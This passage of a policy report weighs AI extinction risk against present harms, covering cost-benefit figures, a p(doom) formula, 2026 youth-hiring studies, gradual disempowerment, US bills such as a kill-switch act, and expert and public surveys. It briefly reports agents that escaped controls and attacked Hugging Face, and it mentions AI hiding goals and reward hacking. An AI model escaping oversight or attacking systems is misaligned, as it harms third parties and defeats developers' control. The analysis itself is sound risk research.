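| Safety research that achieves little | $34 trillion (1% risk) | 0.1% | $34 billion | $0.34 |
| Safety research that works fairly well | $34 trillion (1% risk) | 2% | $680 billion | $6.80 |
| Safety research on a small risk that is easy to reduce | $3.4 trillion (0.1% risk) | 10% | $340 billion | $3.40 |

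Although extinction is by far the bigger harm in the second row, helping workers is the better use of the money. Safety research is a slightly better use in the last row, even though extinction is the smaller harm there. With a 1% risk, the two kinds of programme are equally good value when $100 billion of research removes about 0.9% of that risk. Economists can estimate the first row from the many retraining schemes they have evaluated, but nobody can estimate the other three rows from experience.

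The $6 trillion figure also needs careful interpretation. If companies replace workers with software and keep the savings, money that went to wages goes to shareholders instead, and a sum that weights every dollar equally shows no loss. It may even show a gain if output rises. To count the harm, an analyst has to give more weight to a dollar held by a poorer person.

The curvature in Jones's models provides such a weight. With log utility, a dollar matters twice as much to someone who consumes half the average as to someone who consumes the average. With risk aversion of 2, it matters four times as much. If the workers in the example consume half the average, risk aversion of 2 makes their $6 trillion count about as much as $24 trillion, and the matching extinction risk rises from 0.18% to 0.7%. The owners' gains would reduce that figure, but not by much if the owners are rich. High curvature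 therefore makes a planner more worried about inequality as well as more reluctant to gamble on growth, so someone who uses it to argue for caution about extinction should also apply it to the workers.

Cost-benefit analysis suits other present harms poorly. An analyst can estimate the wages a man loses when faulty face-recognition software leads police to jail him, but most people think the arrest wronged him in a way that cheaper policing for others could not offset. AlgorithmWatch's complaint that expected-value sums leave no room for rights applies to this analysis as much as to longtermism.

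### Where the model of AI enters

Each of these calculations requires a probability of catastrophe, and Growiec and Prettner show how that probability depends on assumptions about AI. They calculate it from four estimated probabilities: that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that it is misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an AI that is aligned at first later becomes misaligned and cannot be corrected (p₄).

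p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Someone with no idea who sets all four probabilities at 0.5 gets a combined probability of 19%. Someone who doubts that such AI will arrive soon and expects people to keep control of it might choose 0.2 for its arrival and 0.1 for each of the others, which gives 0.38%. A third person might be certain that it will arrive but put the chance of a takeover at 0.3 and the last two probabilities at 0.3 and 0.5. That person gets about 20%, close to the first person's result but for quite different reasons. These figures are illustrations, since Growiec and Prettner knew of no survey that had asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

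The same model of AI also determines the benefits. Growiec and Prettner expect explosive growth only if AI makes the decisions, because waiting for human approval would slow everything down, as it did the purchasing system in Gwern's argument. On this view, a tool that reports to people is safer but less lucrative. Jones similarly observes that AI is probably most dangerous in the worlds where it brings the largest gains. An analyst should therefore take the risk and the benefit from the same model. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years depends on a machine powerful enough to take over the world, and anyone who combines it with the low risk of an ordinary technology will find almost any launch worthwhile.

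Estimates of how much spending can reduce the danger also depend on how advanced AI is modeled. Spending should be fairly effective if systems are prone to accidents and fail in small ways first, but much less effective if a network hides its goals.

Jones's test for zero spending gives sceptics and extreme pessimists the same answer. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% spends nothing on safety research, because there is too little risk to prevent. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 10% but thinks a whole year's output would eliminate only 1% of the removable part. Eliminating all of that part is worth 6 years of output, and 0.01 × 10 × 6 = 0.6, so the pessimist also spends nothing. They disagree on Jones's earlier question of whether to use the technology at all. With risk aversion of 2 and 10% growth, a 10% risk is twice what the planner would accept, so the pessimist would stop AI development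 unless it was also expected to make lives much longer.

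## 2025 to 2026: Job loss, concentrated power and the remedies that serve both concerns

The $6 trillion in lost earnings in the last calculation was invented, because nobody yet knows how much work AI will take from people. In 2026 researchers in the United States, France and Canada looked for early signs in payrolls, hiring records and surveys. None found mass unemployment, but they disagree about whether AI has made it harder for young people to find work.

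### Hiring of young workers in three countries

The American figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The Stanford economists used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, from a base of 100).

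Experienced workers show no such gap. Companies have mostly hired fewer beginners and have not dismissed more of them. Beginners' employment has fallen most where people use AI to do a whole task, and is flat or rising where they use it as a helper. Across all ages, employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and do not claim that AI caused them. Other economists had criticized an earlier version of the paper. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed, and Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. The August data are fairly good evidence against the interest-rate explanation. Among firms with records back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 17.9 percentage points behind the least exposed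 fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates changes the gap only to 17.8 points.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9.1 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well leaves 8.0 points, which is not statistically significant. Adjusting for education might remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Even so, the 19% is not a count of jobs that AI has destroyed.

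*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the French central bank, found a similar pattern. According to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, or 75,000 fewer contracts over a year. In the least exposed occupations they fell by 7.5%. Young people also left permanent jobs less often, so the fall in hiring did not shrink the workforce by the same amount.

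The researchers had survey answers on AI use from about 6,000 firms. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* reports that hiring of young people had been weaker since 2022 at the nearly 600 firms that used AI intensively than at the others, but that total employment had not differed significantly. The survey measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap opened, so it cannot establish whether intensive AI use came before the gap.

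It is also unclear whether experience protects people. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes an index of French job vacancies. Among occupations in the same sector, vacancies had grown 12.4% less since ChatGPT's launch for every 10 percentage points of extra exposure to AI. The shortfall was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for jobs requiring less than one. The index measures vacancies rather than hires, so it does not directly contradict the central bank's study, but it is a reason to doubt that only beginners are affected.

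Statistics Canada reached a different conclusion using labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026, as HeadTopics reports in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. In jobs with little exposure to AI, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3%. In jobs where AI could replace workers, it fell only from 3.2% to 3%. Hiring in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic.

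The Canadian age group includes teenagers, many of whom work in shops and restaurants, so a problem limited to new graduates could easily go unnoticed in it. AI has probably contributed to the fall in hiring for some office jobs, but the studies do not establish how much. As DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) points out, AI can also create demand for labour by making workers more productive, and researchers cannot yet work out the total effect.

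### Gradual disempowerment

A company that hires fewer beginners also depends a little less on people. Jan Kulveit and colleagues built an account of existential risk on this dependence in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that institutions serve people partly because they need human labour and consent. Employers need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In outline, their argument has six steps:

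1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, including management, government and the making of culture.
2. Competition pushes organisations to use it. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and rival states put similar pressure on each other.
3. Wages become a smaller share of the economy, and governments get more of their revenue from AI and less from workers.
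4. Strikes, boycotts and refusals to serve lose their force, so institutions have less reason to do what people want.
5. The loss spreads from one area to another. Companies that have grown rich on AI can influence laws and news, which makes it harder for voters to use the state to correct the economy.
6. People lose the influence they would need to reverse the process, and perhaps eventually the resources they need to live.

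None of the machines has to seek power or disobey. Each could do exactly what its owner asks.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose a government raises $80 billion of its $100 billion revenue from taxes on wages. If half the workforce strikes for a year, the government loses $40 billion. If automation then reduces revenue from wage taxes to $10 billion, and taxes on AI companies make up the difference, the same strike costs the government $5 billion, and it can afford to wait for the strike to end.

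But people have power as voters as well as workers. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments protect pensions because pensioners vote. Norway gets a large part of its revenue from oil and is still a democracy. These examples weaken the argument but don't refute it, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs most of its citizens to work. No state has yet been able to do without its people's labour, so nobody knows whether voting rights would last if one could.

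Another difficulty for the argument is that shareholders control a company whether its staff are people or machines. If they kept that control, a few people would become enormously powerful, which is different from humanity losing power altogether. It would still be an existential harm if nobody could ever remove them. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, since giving everyone shares would help against a small group of owners but would help much less if the owners had also handed their decisions to AI.

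People might also notice the trend and stop it, perhaps with the help of AI advisers. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that whoever stops first falls behind their competitors. That argument is strong for a single company but weaker for a large country, which can impose the same rule on all its companies.

The labour data suggest that the process has hardly begun. In the ADP sample, even the most exposed fifth of occupations employed more people in June 2026 than in November 2022. But the data also show that employers who need fewer people can hire less instead of dismissing anyone, and the people they don't hire are unable to strike.

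### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

In Kulveit's account, institutions may work very efficiently while people lose their say. Atoosa Kasirzadeh is more concerned with institutions that break. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is that of one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that ends or permanently cripples humanity. In accumulative risk, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken society over years until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse.

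The damage could be easy to miss. Suppose a country has three independent safeguards against a major cyberattack: backup power, a trusted press and working courts. Suppose also that each works 90% of the time, and that the country collapses only if all three fail. The chance of collapse after an attack is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If years of smaller harms leave each safeguard working only half the time, the chance rises to 1 in 8, even though no single harm looked like a threat to the country's existence.

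The harms would multiply only if they continued without any response. But a bank that suffers a fraud usually tightens its security, and a scandal can lead to a better law. Countries have also recovered from collapse many times, so Kasirzadeh's argument needs a further reason why the collapse it describes would be worldwide and permanent. Her paper gives a scenario and an analysis of how the harms might interact, but no measurements of how fast they accumulate.

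If she is right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk, and the two compete for attention less than people suppose. Some present harms would still matter more to survival than others. Election fraud, for example, would probably rank well above a poor film recommendation. To compare them, a funder would have to ask which safeguard each harm weakens and whether other safeguards depend on that safeguard.

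### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also focus more on society than on AI itself, but they are much more optimistic about how society will cope. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. A new method can spread among researchers in weeks, but adoption depends on how quickly organisations change their habits, training and rules, and regulators slow it further in fields such as medicine. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and how work was done.

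Narayanan and Kapoor think courts, insurers and regulators have time to adapt. They expect people to keep control of AI through familiar methods, such as monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system can access. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies because this concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed if one of those companies makes a serious mistake. They prefer to build resilience, including better defences against cyberattacks and more capable public institutions.

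By 2026, adoption data supported part of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed about 7,000 French firms between February and April. Two thirds of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, little more than three years after it had reached the public. They used it mainly in support functions, and only 31% of them, or about a fifth of all the firms, had seen any gain in productivity. Over the next three years, they expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment. Such wide but shallow use is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, although three years of data cannot test a forecast that covers decades.

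Slow diffusion may not protect workers as well as they suggest. A firm that expects AI to do its junior work next year can stop recruiting juniors now, which harms workers before the firm has reorganised or started using the technology.

An average across the economy is also a poor guide to the most dangerous uses, because AI companies adopt their own systems first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had got past the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. One escape does not show that such controls usually fail, but it does show that a serious accident can happen inside an AI developer while other businesses are still trying out chatbots.

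### The proposals before Congress

The remedies that follow from these models overlap more than the models themselves. By early December 2026, members of the United States Congress had proposed versions of several of these remedies. The table draws on Kyler (2026), *Legislation to control AI is promising*, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

| Proposal | Main measures |
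|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, Obernolte) | Transparency and incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, power to halt the release of dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for developers, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
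| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | A shutdown mechanism in the most advanced systems, and federal power to order its use |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | A permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until a new regulator sets safeguards |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Reports of security breaches and incidents to the Commerce Department |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (Lawler) | Federal standards for tracking and controlling agents |

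Kyler writes that the FRONTIER Act would override certain state laws. A draft that its two sponsors circulated in June would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The act has since been revised, and Transformer reports that it would now leave stronger state laws in place but set no binding federal safety standards.

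None of these proposals is law, and any that Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and President Trump could veto any that do. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has encouraged the industry to police itself. In September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety.

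### Audits, incident reports and liability

Audits and incident reports can reduce both economic harm and existential risk, and they cost little compared with the other remedies. Reports are most useful when developers share them. Suppose the same fault in several developers' systems shows up in 1 of every 1,000 deployments. A developer with 200 deployments has an 18% chance of seeing it. If ten such developers pool their reports, the chance that at least one has seen it is 86%.

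Their effect depends on which harms the law requires people to look for. The FRONTIER Act calls for reports of critical safety incidents, and a program that unfairly rejects job applicants would probably not count as one. Gradual disempowerment might never produce a reportable incident. Congress could widen the rules to cover discrimination and ask large employers how they use AI and how many junior posts they have cut. Economists would then have the year-by-year figures on AI use that the French study lacked.

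Audits also become harder as systems improve. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all developers of frontier AI, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

Liability makes a developer pay for the damage its systems do. It works well for fraud, security breaches and other harms that a court can trace and a company can afford, but badly for extinction, because no court would remain to enforce it. It also gives too little protection against disasters that cause more damage than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans to release a system with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion, and liability gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention.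 Compulsory insurance would help only up to the limit of what insurers can pay.

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability seems to cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would not help a clerk replaced by software, because the software did what its owner intended.

### Slower development and licensing

Slowing development gives researchers more time to make advanced systems safe, but it also delays growth and medical progress, a tradeoff Jones and Bostrom tried to quantify. It is a less direct remedy for job loss. French firms were still using the AI they already had in shallow ways, so they could keep automating work for years after developers stopped releasing better models. To protect workers, a government would also have to slow adoption, for example by requiring notice before large-scale automation. A pause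 would also keep today's leading companies ahead unless the law made them share access.

If a pause in AI development in the United States simply moved the work to another country, Americans would give up the benefits for little extra safety. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would therefore reduce the risk of extinction much more as part of an international agreement than alone.

Licensing involves the clearest trade-off between reducing existential risk and preventing concentrated power. Under the MONITOR Act, the government could refuse to let a company release a dangerous model, and officials can watch a few large developers more closely than hundreds of small ones. But if approval costs $50 million per model, a developer with a $10 billion budget spends 0.5% of it on approving one model, while a developer with $100 million spends half. Small competitors drop out, and the survivors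 can charge more and have more influence over the regulator, which in Kulveit's account is itself a step towards catastrophe.

Congress could reduce this cost by exempting small developers whose systems fall below a capability threshold. Approval before release would not prevent accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators inside companies are a better way to address such accidents.

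### Open weights and redistribution

A developer can counter concentrated power by publishing a model's weights, so that anyone can run and modify it. Customers then have an alternative to the largest companies, and outsiders can study the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute did when it repeated Anthropic's work on reward hacking. But cheap, open models also make it easier to automate jobs, so open release spreads the gains from AI more widely but does not necessarily save anyone's job.

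Releasing a model's weights openly increases some existential risks because nobody can recall them. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the shutdown mechanism that the AI Kill Switch Act requires would be of little use on thousands of privately owned machines. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that defenders can use open models too, and that society should strengthen the targets of an attack. This is persuasive for phishing emails, where a filter can stop most of the harm, but less so for engineered pandemics, where one successful attack could be catastrophic. Releasing weaker models openly and testing the strongest ones first would keep much of the benefit, though someone would have to decide which models need testing.

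Redistribution directly addresses the economic harm. Paying every American $10,000 a year would cost $3.4 trillion, or about 12% of the country's output. Most governments could not afford that share now, but they might if AI made the economy several times larger. The proposals in the table would not replace any lost wages. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for separate legislation on workers' welfare.

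Payments do almost nothing to stop a misaligned machine, and they could make faster development politically easier by reducing workers' opposition. Their value against gradual disempowerment depends on their form. A government can cut a benefit when its recipients have lost the power to resist, which is the situation Kulveit and his co-authors fear. Shares in AI companies would be harder to take away and would give people both an income and a vote on how those companies behave.

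## 2025 to 2026: How experts and the public rank the risks

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has put it below 1%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such differences.

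### Tool beliefs and agent beliefs

Field emailed a survey to about 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading conference. He got 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Another 9% were safety researchers, mostly from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5, and two sets of answers tended to go together:

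- AI as a controllable tool: future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (37% agreed), people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (35%), and catastrophic risks are generally overstated (43%).
- AI as an uncontrollable agent: drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI (51%), and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77%).

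This is close to the division between Karnofsky and Yudkowsky in 2012, but it does not split people into two distinct groups. Field linked two answers when their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that the risks are overstated.

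Respondents who saw AI as a tool tended to want faster AI progress. Those who wanted AI better than the best human scientists "soon" averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, compared with 1.8 among those who would never build it.

Respondents who knew more about safety research were generally more concerned. Those who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. "Scalable oversight" means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

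Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share of respondents who had heard of instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it well or fairly well. A table in the paper shows that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. But the few safety researchers in the sample could produce the −0.23 almost by themselves. They averaged about 1.6 on the statement that risks are overstated, and everyone else averaged about 3.3. Suppose the safety researchers averaged 3.7 for familiarity on a scale from 0 to 4, and the others 1.1. Even if familiarity made no difference within either group, combining the groups would give a correlation of

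0.09 × 0.91 × 2.6 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.2) = −0.23

The first two numbers are the groups' shares of the sample, the next two are the gaps between their averages, and the last two are the standard deviations of all the answers. The familiarity figures are guesses, so the exact match is a coincidence. Still, a correlation among the academics alone would be much better evidence for Field's explanation.

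Even a strong correlation would not show that a person's model of AI determines their priorities. Someone who already fears extinction may read the safety literature and pick up its vocabulary and its picture of AI. Colleagues or an employer could also influence both the person's model and their priorities. Some of the statements also overlap, because anyone who thinks people can always turn off a dangerous AI has already largely accepted that the risk is overstated.

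An experiment could separate these explanations by changing people's picture of AI and checking whether their priorities change too. Field did something similar, randomly giving each respondent one of four readings. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not enough to rule out chance, and Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario had much the same effect as the *WIRED* article. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. The readings also argued about danger in general, so even a clear change in concern would not have shown that people's picture of AI caused it.

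### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts how large each risk was, which Field had not done. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

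The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to misalignment. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than 1 million deaths, a cost of more than $100 billion, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts answered once for business as usual and once for a world where governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

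| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With mitigation, the estimates were also 11% for inequality and unemployment, and 12% for environmental harm. The experts therefore thought a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment slightly more likely than one from misalignment. The order of the top risks is unreliable because the margins of error overlap. Under business as usual, for example, the range was 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 25% for power centralisation.

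The threshold makes it hard to say which of these risks is worse. The United States values a statistical life at about $10 million, so a million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. A loss of $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of a year's American output, so a wave of layoffs could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. Human extinction falls in the same category, although it would kill 8,000 times as many people as the minimum for a catastrophe.

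If the 11% for inequality and unemployment refers to losses of $200 billion, the expected loss is $22 billion. If a tenth of the 9% for misalignment refers to extinction, the expected toll from misalignment is 72 million deaths, or $720 trillion at $10 million per death. But if all of the 9% refers to software failures that cost $200 billion, the expected loss from misalignment is $18 billion, and inequality and unemployment are the bigger problem. The experts' answers are compatible with both readings of the 9%.

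Saeri and colleagues admit that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that.

The definitions also combine different models of AI. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm from abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the cause is a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction. Someone who fears people misusing AI as a tool and someone who fears AI scheming as an agent could both give it 21.5%, so its top ranking doesn't show which model respondents hold.

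The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Comparing the ratings for misalignment and unemployment therefore partly means comparing two groups of specialists, each of which may be especially worried about its own subject. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation and 22.1% disinformation. This is a fairer comparison, and the experts agreed little, since no risk was a top-three concern for as many as 30% of them.

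The percentages may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Forecasters in tournaments have estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they were considering events that kill about 800 million people, so the difference in definitions probably explains much of the gap. However, the study ended eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some of the experts might give higher figures now.

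### What the public fears

The share of Americans who appear to fear extinction depends heavily on the question. Polls in 2026 put it at 73%, 33% and 27%.

The highest figure comes from a September Quinnipiac University poll that asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Of those polled, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 could reasonably give either answer.

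In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 73% for AI hacking secure computers, 65% for the loss of many jobs and 54% for greater inequality, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The lowest figure for extinction is from a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran around the beginning of June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, as Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

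Events may explain some of the differences. The June poll came before the attack on Hugging Face. By late September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Even so, the 73% is not the share of Americans who expect extinction.

Job loss is the more widely expected harm. In June, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% expected more, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expect job losses also tend to be more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. That fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that worry about one kind of harm does not consistently reduce worry about another.

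Americans also lean towards the tool model when asked to choose. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. A respondent could therefore be very concerned about human survival while mainly fearing the misuse of AI by other people.

Polls are a poor guide to how the public ranks discrimination by software. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that surveys of the general public have to avoid technical language and that her team would not use the term "algorithmic bias". Pollsters can describe the problem in plain words, but the polls covered here asked mainly about jobs, security and survival.

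American opinion is also unusual. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than felt negative. An AI treaty would bind many people whose views differ from those of the Americans in these polls.

### From a ranking to a budget

Contrary to some common claims, these surveys show that concern about catastrophe extends beyond safety researchers, and that experts who study AI risks also consider harms other than runaway machines. Field's academics averaged 3.95 out of 5 on the statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The Delphi panel rated concentrated power among the highest risks, and it remained above 10% after mitigation, as did inequality and unemployment.

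But a funder also needs to know what an extra dollar would achieve, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask which remedies work or what they cost. Comparing their two scenarios gives only a rough indication. Experts estimated that mitigation would cut the chance of catastrophe by 9.5 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and by 7 for power centralisation. Dangerous capabilities may be easier to deal with, or the larger drop may only reflect a higher starting estimate, since both risks fell by roughly 40%. The researchers left "pragmatic" mitigation vague, so one expert may have pictured a few audits and another an international treaty.

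The polls show a similar gap between worry and priority. In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked Americans how important various aims should be for the government. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). People rated each aim separately, so they could support both without deciding which deserved more money. In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its pace was about right and 8% said too slow.

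In a survey described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, more voters chose economic disruption than AI escaping human control when they had to pick which worried them more. But a person may be more worried by the likelier harm and still want the government to spend more on preventing the worse one.

Believing that extinction is likely hardly seems to affect how voters rank AI against other issues. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and about 7% of that group (2 of the 27 percentage points) named AI as one of their top two issues, compared with 6% of all voters. Those who thought extinction likely but didn't name AI may think the danger is distant, doubt that the government can do anything about it, or not have meant their answer literally.

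Experts' opinions are most useful on questions of fact, such as how likely an accident is. How much risk to accept in return for growth or longer lives is partly a question of values, so the public's opinion matters in its own right. Häggström's demand for majority consent makes this kind of polling important, but pollsters rarely specify what people would have to give up. In the September poll, 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. Quinnipiac University Poll did not specify the length of the delay, and people who would accept six months might refuse ten years.
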